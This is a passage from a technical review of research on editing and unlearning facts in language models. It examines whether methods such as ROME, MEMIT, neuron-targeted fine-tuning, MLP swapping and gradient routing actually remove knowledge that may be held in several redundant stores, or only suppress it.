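The probabilities reported for LLaMA-3.2 are even stranger. The original answers had an average probability of about 0.00002 before the edit, and the new answers had one of about 0.0002 after it. A model would hardly ever give an answer with a probability that low, so the researchers may have measured the wrong tokens.

A single mask reversed most of the edits, including edits to facts it wasn't trained on. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the original fact rather than overwrite it.

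The old answer may come from a second store, since other layers could have kept promoting it, as in the Dodoma example. But it could also come from the edited layer. ROME adds its change to the old weights, so the sum still contains them. If the mask disrupts the added part, the layer may produce nearly its original output again, even if no other layer ever stored the fact.

In a simpler method tried for comparison, Holmov and colleagues set to zero the 30 per cent of weights that the edit had changed most, and the model preferred the original answer again in over 90 per cent of cases. This also erased the old values of those weights, which suggests that this preference didn't depend much on them. A stronger test would be to zero the layer's whole output matrix in an unedited model and see how many of the facts it can still recall.

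The mask is more selective than this comparison method. It removed about 10 per cent of the weights, and only 18 per cent of those were among the ones ROME had changed most. Holmov and colleagues therefore examined the mask's effect on the rest of the model by calculating how much the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer add to the answer's logit. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the edited layer's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55, and attention in later layers then promoted the new answer strongly. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer's contribution changed less, but those of attention in layers 19 to 21 rose sharply. The mask removed these rises but left most later feed-forward contributions much the same.

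Holmov and colleagues describe this as edits hijacking attention. A simpler reading is that ROME writes at the subject's name, and only attention can carry the new signal from there to the last word, so any strong edit at the name should increase what attention contributes. This could happen even if the heads attend no more to the name than before, because the edit changes the vector they copy from it.

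The researchers also kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. They conclude that edits need these weights. ROME clearly depends on them, but over a third of its edits succeeded without them. Masking the same number of random weights would show how much of the drop comes from general damage to the layer.

Writing a new fact into several layers doesn't give the model several stores of it. In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT spread its changes over five layers, but removing 4.5 per cent of the weights in the last of these layers (0.9 per cent of the weights in all five) reversed 74 per cent of the test edits.

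Edits can also fail without any further change to the weights. In 2025, Jiakuan Xie and colleagues described what they call superficial editing, in which an edited model reverts to its original answer when given an adversarial prompt. According to Holmov and colleagues, that study found two contributing factors, the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name in earlier layers and particular attention heads in later layers. This is further evidence that the old answer can remain available after an edit, but it doesn't show how many stores supply it.

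Holmov and colleagues think suppression also explains why edits often don't carry over to related questions. The edit to Canada's capital that Niu and colleagues tested is an example, but it would also fail to carry over if the model stored each direction of the fact separately.

### Training only the degenerate neurons

An obvious way to edit a fact with several stores is to change all of them. Chen and colleagues tried something like this in their 2025 paper by training only the DKNs found by their clustering method. They used 3,334 TempLAMA facts with entries for both 2018 and 2019, and identified the DKNs from the 2018 questions. They replaced the 2019 answers with wrong ones, so that the models couldn't already know them, and turned these altered facts into short prose passages for training.

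They first trained all the weights of GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b on these passages and measured how much each neuron changed. With $k$ and $v$ for a neuron's input and output weights before training, and $k'$ and $v'$ for the same weights afterwards, the change is

$$\Delta P = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\lVert k' - k\rVert}{\lVert k\rVert}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\lVert v' - v\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\right)^2}$$

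where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. A neuron counted as changed if it passed 4 per cent of the largest change in GPT-2, or 5 per cent in LLaMA2. The table gives the share of each set of neurons that changed this much.

| Set of neurons | GPT-2 | LLaMA2-7b |
|---|---:|---:|
| DKNs | 80.34% | 81.95% |
| Knowledge neurons | 60.98% | 51.80% |
| Random neurons | 3.19% | 0.59% |

The DKNs are far above chance, but so are the knowledge neurons in general. We would expect this even without degeneracy, because training on a new answer to nearly the same question is likely to change many of the neurons that most affect the old answer.

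Chen and colleagues argue that the extra overlap for DKNs isn't an artefact, because the clustering uses the weights from before training and the changes happen independently of those weights. However, their measure of change also depends on the original weights. It divides each change by their size, so the same change counts for more in a neuron with small weights. Comparing DKNs with other neurons that have similar weights and attribution scores would show how much this matters.

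In a second experiment, the researchers trained only a chosen set of neurons on the 2019 passages and froze the rest of the model. They then tested the model on the new facts, on reworded questions about them, and on the 2018 facts it had learned in an earlier round of training. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Neurons trained | New facts | New facts, reworded | Old facts | Published average |
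|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | DKNs | 57.81 | 51.06 | 53.19 | 54.07 |
| GPT-2 | Other knowledge neurons | 54.71 | 31.91 | 50.08 | 45.87 |
| GPT-2 | Random | 13.24 | 7.90 | 40.92 | 21.09 |
| GPT-2 | All | 62.91 | 56.03 | 18.98 | 46.25 |
| LLaMA2-7b | DKNs | 68.21 | 59.85 | 62.88 | 63.75 |
| LLaMA2-7b | Other knowledge neurons | 64.71 | 51.86 | 60.77 | 59.07 |
| LLaMA2-7b | Random | 47.98 | 41.04 | 48.04 | 46.19 |
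| LLaMA2-7b | All | 69.18 | 59.92 | 35.71 | 55.95 |

(The published averages differ from the averages of the three columns by up to about one point, but the ranking is the same either way.)

On LLaMA2, training only the DKNs gave an average accuracy of 63.75 per cent, compared with 55.95 per cent for full fine-tuning. The whole advantage comes from the old facts, on which accuracy was 62.88 per cent with DKNs and 35.71 per cent with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning did slightly better on the new facts. Training fewer weights gives a model less opportunity to lose old facts, whichever weights are trained. Even training random neurons left LLaMA2 with 48.04 per cent accuracy on the old facts. A fairer comparison would stop full fine-tuning once the model had learned as many new facts as it did with DKNs.

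The other knowledge neurons are a stronger baseline, and on LLaMA2 they came within five points of the DKNs. The effect sizes (Cohen's $d$) for new and old facts were at most 0.10 in both models. The only large difference was on reworded questions in GPT-2, where the effect size was 0.79.

This baseline doesn't isolate degeneracy either. Chen and colleagues matched the two sets in number but not in attribution score or connectivity. The DKNs had also passed the clustering method's probability filter, so they may simply have more influence on the answer. A direct test would train one of a fact's groups and freeze the others. If each group is a store, the frozen ones should keep promoting the old answer, and the change should be less reliable than after training all the groups together.

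### Replacing the whole feed-forward layer

Researchers can avoid choosing neurons by replacing an entire feed-forward layer with a new one that stores the revised set of facts. This method, called MLP swapping, requires no further training after the swap. Dugan and colleagues tried it in transformers with only one layer. When they changed 10 per cent of the facts, swapping scored about twice as high as ROME, MEMIT and the later method AlphaEdit. The loss on words that weren't part of a fact rose by only about 3 per cent.

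Garcia and colleagues repeated the idea on a synthetic task about books and their authors, again with a one-layer transformer. Their score combines whether the model gives the new answers, whether it does so for reworded prompts, and whether the other facts stay correct. With 10 per cent of the facts changed, swapping scored 0.999 and AlphaEdit, the best of the other methods, scored 0.550. Perplexity on other words rose by 2 per cent. In a separate test on layers whose weights they had calculated directly instead of training, swapping scored above 0.98 and the best other method scored 0.847.

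In the layers that Garcia and colleagues construct, half the neurons may be enough to supply every fact, so an edit to the other half might leave the old answers in place. Swapping the layer removes that risk because it replaces all the neurons. But whoever builds the new layer needs a complete list of the facts it should hold, including the 90 per cent that stay the same. Nobody has such a list for a pretrained language model, and its feed-forward layers also do much besides storing facts.

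These small models also avoid the problem of a second store. They have one feed-forward layer, which Garcia and colleagues froze while training the rest of the transformer to use it. The near-perfect score after swapping suggests that the facts came almost entirely from that layer. In a model with 32 layers, replacing one would leave any stores in the other 31 untouched. One could study that case by building a two-layer model, putting the same facts in both feed-forward layers and swapping only one. The model's answer would then depend on which layer contributes more to the logit margin.

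## Deleting a fact that has more than one store

Researchers sometimes want to remove an answer from a trained model without replacing it, for example when the model has memorised someone's phone number. They call this unlearning. A replacement only has to outscore the old answer, so it can succeed while several stores still promote that answer. Deletion, however, has to reach every set of neurons that can produce the answer on its own. Moving the answer out of first place is also not enough, because a phone number that ranks second among the model's guesses is still a leak.

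### How a test can miss a surviving store

Suppose three sets of neurons, A, B and C, can each supply the answer "Dodoma", the only competing answer is "Dar es Salaam", and the rest of the model makes the logit for Dar es Salaam 2 higher than the logit for Dodoma. For the prompt "The capital of Tanzania is", A and B each add 5 to Dodoma's logit margin and C adds 1. For "The Tanzanian government has its official seat in", A and C each add 5 and B adds 1. An attribution method that uses only the first prompt finds A and B but misses C, because C contributes little to that prompt's answer.

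| Sets switched off | First wording: margin | First wording: probability | Second wording: margin | Second wording: probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 9 | 0.9999 | 9 | 0.9999 |
| A and B | −1 | 0.27 | 3 | 0.95 |
| A, B and C | −2 | 0.12 | −2 | 0.12 |

With A and B off, the model gives Dar es Salaam a higher probability than Dodoma on the first wording, so the deletion passes a test that uses only this wording. On the second wording, the model still gives Dodoma a probability of 0.95. If C had added 5 on both wordings, the deletion would have failed the first test. Repeating the search on many wordings with A and B already off would reveal C.

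### What remains after unlearning

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) ran an early test of deletion in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*. They took 587 facts that GPT-J could state and used ROME to make the model give a meaningless word instead, one fact at a time. The edits worked almost perfectly by the usual measure. But they counted a fact as recovered if the answer appeared among 20 candidate answers drawn from the model, and by that standard they recovered 38 per cent of the facts from the intermediate layers and 29 per cent by rewording the question.

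Some of these hits may be luck, since 20 guesses at a person's mother tongue would cover most of the likely languages. Running the same test on a model that had never learned the facts would show how many hits to expect from luck. Luck is less likely to explain the 18 per cent of facts recovered with a single guess.

Recovery was higher after MEMIT than after ROME, at up to 73 per cent from intermediate layers and 49 per cent from rewording, even though MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers and might be expected to reach more stores. Patil and colleagues caution that MEMIT's edits also changed the output less strongly. When they extended the ROME edit to remove the answer from intermediate layers too, recovery from those layers fell to 2.4 per cent, but recovery from rewording was still 28 per cent.

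Later researchers tested how easily further training restores the forgotten facts. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of these facts and tested them on others that couldn't be guessed from the first group. The models regained 88 per cent of the accuracy they had before unlearning. The retraining data didn't contain the tested facts, so the models must still have held them. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that even training on unrelated data could restore almost all of the lost performance.

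More recent tests vary in the strength of their evidence. The method in *BLADE* (2026) has the best forgetting score of the eight compared, but its results worsen after one further round of training on the forgotten texts. Those texts contain the answers, so the model may have relearned them. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) uses a better reference, a model trained only on the data to be kept. It retrains each unlearned model on a tenth of the forgotten data and measures how much of an answer the model must be given before it reproduces the rest. One method, NPO, stayed close to the reference throughout when combined with the paper's new way of updating weights. This result may be too optimistic for facts a model learned in its original training, because Deeb and Roger's results suggest that tests on facts taught in a separate, later stage can overestimate how well unlearning lasts.

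Researchers can also look for remaining knowledge without retraining the model. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measures how much information about the forgotten data remains in a model's internal representations. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, this measure correlated strongly with the success of later recovery attempts.

### Whether it helps to target located components

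If facts can be recovered because unlearning changed the wrong parts of the model, choosing better parts should make the unlearning last longer. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) targeted the feed-forward layers that look up a fact rather than the components that only read it out, since other components could still read a fact left in place.

Researchers taught three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. In one version they trained only the lookup layers, and in another the same number of weights in components chosen by causal tracing. They then retrained each model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. As much as 63 per cent of the forgotten information returned after the edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after the edits to lookup layers. There were only three sports,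 so guessing would be right about a third of the time, and the 20 per cent is not clear evidence that any knowledge survived.

The lookup edits also carried over better to multiple-choice questions. After the edits based on causal tracing, simple classifiers could still predict an athlete's original sport from the early layers almost perfectly. They did much worse after the lookup edits, partly because Guo and colleagues had chosen the lookup layers by finding where such classifiers begin to succeed. The relearning result comes from this one task. On CounterFact, hardly any of the deleted knowledge returned, whichever components the researchers had trained.

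Later work gives mixed support. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments and found that unlearning does not require changing one particular set of weights. But researchers normally cannot independently check whether they have located a fact correctly.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by choosing where the facts would be stored. They trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Text about each group could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights. After unlearning, they scored how well the changes picked out the right weights. The score is the probability that a weight from the right set shows a stronger sign of change than a weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance.

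For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods, SimNPO, scored 0.515. It suppressed the addresses well but hardly targeted the weights that held them. A simple method that was given the weights to change scored 0.915. To test how well the deletions lasted, the researchers trained the models on other people's details and then checked for the deleted addresses again. Many addresses returned after the two methods that try to locate knowledge first, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after the method that was given the weights.

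For phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the informed method did, so targeting the right weights isn't always necessary. The informed method's task was also easier than it would be in an ordinary model, because the details it had to preserve were in separate weights.

### How far redundancy explains the recovery

Redundancy alone doesn't predict that a model will fail after unlearning and then recover after retraining. If unlearning misses a store that is active on the test question, the model should keep answering correctly without retraining. A missed store can explain the recovery only if something keeps it inactive until retraining. A missed store better explains leaks through reworded questions, as with set C above.

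There are at least three other explanations. Unlearning may leave the stores alone and train later parts of the model to suppress the output, or it may weaken the right stores but stop too early. The model may also really lose the fact, then relearn or infer it from related facts in the retraining data. One could distinguish these explanations by recording how much each set of neurons adds to the answer's logit before unlearning, after unlearning, and after retraining. This would also require a reference model that never learned the fact. The table is based on the assumption that unlearning targeted A and B.

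| Explanation | A and B after unlearning | Source of the recovered answer | Recovery compared with the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed store | Contribute nothing | C | Faster |
| Suppressed output | Contribute as before, but later parts cancel it | A and B | Faster |
| Unlearning stopped too early | Contribute less | A and B | Faster |
| Relearning or inference | Contribute nothing | Newly changed weights | About the same |

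Suppressing A, B and C in turn in the recovered model would identify the source of the answer. No study cited here reports all of these measurements, but several provide evidence against explanations in the table. Deeb and Roger's design makes inference from related facts unlikely, and Doshi and Stickland's unrelated training data couldn't have taught the model the facts again.

Suppression has more direct support. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) located weight vectors that encode particular concepts in two openly available models. Existing unlearning methods barely altered these vectors and mostly kept the model from using them. Directly removing the vectors removed the associated knowledge. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) likewise reports that small changes near the output can make a model seem to have forgotten while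 its internal features stay intact.

Distillation, which trains a second model to imitate the outputs of the first, provides further evidence. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), models distilled from unlearned ones were much slower to relearn the forgotten material, in some cases nearly as slow as a model that had never seen it. This fits the view that the unlearned model still held information that didn't appear in its outputs, but it doesn't show whether that information was in a missed store or a suppressed one.

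The results from LACUNA are the strongest evidence that redundancy isn't necessary for a fact to return after unlearning. Training wrote each person's details into a single known set of weights, 5 per cent of the total, and the details still came back. Several subsets of those weights could each be sufficient to produce the details, but their return didn't require a second store elsewhere in the model.

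Languages are a possible exception. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) separates the weight changes for a task into a component that languages share and a smaller remainder for each language. Removing the shared component caused forgetting across languages, while removing one language's remainder mainly affected that language. A deletion tested only in English could therefore leave something behind in Swahili. But this looks more like one shared store with additions than a full copy for each language.

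Facts also differ in how hard they are to remove. Cheng (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, found that easily forgotten examples depend on short pathways in the early and middle layers, while harder ones depend on longer pathways that run closer to the output. Pathway length doesn't show how many alternative pathways there are, so it doesn't measure redundancy.

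Researchers could test this more directly by training a model to store the same facts in two known sets of weights. If the model could still give an answer it was meant to unlearn, they could tell whether that answer came from the set the method had missed.

### Confining knowledge to known weights

It may be easier to decide where a model will store something before it learns it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by changing backpropagation, the procedure that works backwards through a network to calculate how each part should change. For text $i$ and a unit $v$ of the network, the modified gradient of the loss $L$ is

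$$\frac{\tilde\partial L_i}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L_i}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

The sum runs over the units $u$ that read directly from $v$. The mask $\alpha$ is 1 where the training signal may pass and 0 where it may not, and the experimenter chooses it for each text. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. The mask changes only the learning, so the model still uses all its parts to make predictions.

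Cloud and colleagues tried to remove stories about forests from a small model trained on children's stories:

1. Add extra neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On chosen words in the forest stories, slow down or even reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that the extra neurons do most of the learning.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on other stories to repair the damage.

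When the researchers had labelled only some of the forest stories, routing worked better than leaving the labelled ones out of training. The likely reason is an effect they call absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned to predict forest stories, they also help predict the unlabelled ones, which leaves less for the original neurons to learn. When the researchers had labelled every story, leaving the forest stories out was the most robust method. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to how much text they had routed.

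In a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on biology text by 1.69 and on general text by 1.94, so the immediate damage wasn't selective. It became selective only after a little retraining. Even though the retraining used biology text, the loss there stayed 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for general text. These are perplexity increases of about 20 and 3 per cent.

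Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. It applies the mask to the gradients of the weights themselves. For simple gradient descent, the update on a text $x$ would be

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, M_x \odot \nabla_\theta L(x)$$

where $\theta$ is the list of all weights, $\eta$ is the step size and $M_x$ is a list of ones and zeros that multiplies the gradient entry by entry. The researchers reserve some weights for the knowledge they may want to remove, and treat texts in three ways:

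| Text | When the model predicts | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | All weights on | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as another topic | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | All weights on | All weights |

The second row trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights. To remove the topic after training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

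They tested this on a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. After they removed these, the model needed 350 steps of retraining on a mix that included biology text to bring its loss on biology down to that of an ordinary model. A model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 350. After RMU, a common method that unlearns after training by scrambling internal activations, the model needed only 50 steps, too few for it to have learned the topic in the ordinary way.

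The method can still leave a second store. If an article about medicine states a biological fact, the other weights can learn the fact from that article. Shilov and colleagues measured this kind of leakage in smaller models trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. When they left 20 per cent of the Spanish text unlabelled, the other weights learned about as much Spanish from its 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would from just under 1 million. Leakage fell as the models grew, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

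Reserving weights made training on general topics about 5 to 6 per cent less efficient. The tests measured loss on text, not whether the models could still answer particular questions. The method also requires developers to choose the topic before training, so they can't use it to delete a single fact about someone who asks later.

### What removing every set costs

Deleting a fact from degenerate stores also damages other facts, because each store holds more than that one fact. For example, store A might hold the capitals Dodoma, Tokyo and Nairobi, store B might hold Dodoma, Ottawa and Nairobi, and store C might hold Dodoma and Canberra.

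| Sets removed | Capitals lost |
|---|---|
| A | Tokyo |
| A and B | Tokyo, Ottawa, Nairobi |
| A, B and C | Dodoma, Tokyo, Ottawa, Nairobi, Canberra |

Deleting Dodoma makes the model lose four other capitals as well. The losses can grow faster than the number of sets removed, because the model can still recall Nairobi after losing either A or B, but not after losing both.

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested whether sharing between topics increases the collateral damage from unlearning. They used selective gradient masking for different fractions of training to produce six models whose representations of biology overlapped with those of other topics to different degrees. They then left the reserved weights in place and applied three ordinary unlearning methods to every model.

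At the same amount of forgetting, the model with the most overlap lost about four times as much performance on other topics as the models with the least overlap under two of the methods. Under the third, it lost about 1.3 times as much, a difference within the margin of error. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the masking could have changed other properties of the models too. They also varied the overlap between whole topics rather than the number of stores per fact, so the result supports only the part of the argument about shared work.

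Patil and colleagues found a similar problem when deleting single facts. More aggressive editing made the facts harder to recover by rewording the question, but it changed accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 percentage points. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same trade-off across existing methods, which tend either to leave knowledge recoverable or to do too much damage. However, *RepSelect* (2026) reports a better trade-off in three families of models, with much more unlearning of hazardous biology for the same disruption to ordinary text.

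Removing whole neurons is also a crude way to delete a fact. Garcia and colleagues know each term in the output weights of the layer they constructed, so one could instead subtract Dodoma's term and leave those for Tokyo and Ottawa in place. In a trained language model, one would first have to work out which part of each shared weight belongs to Dodoma.
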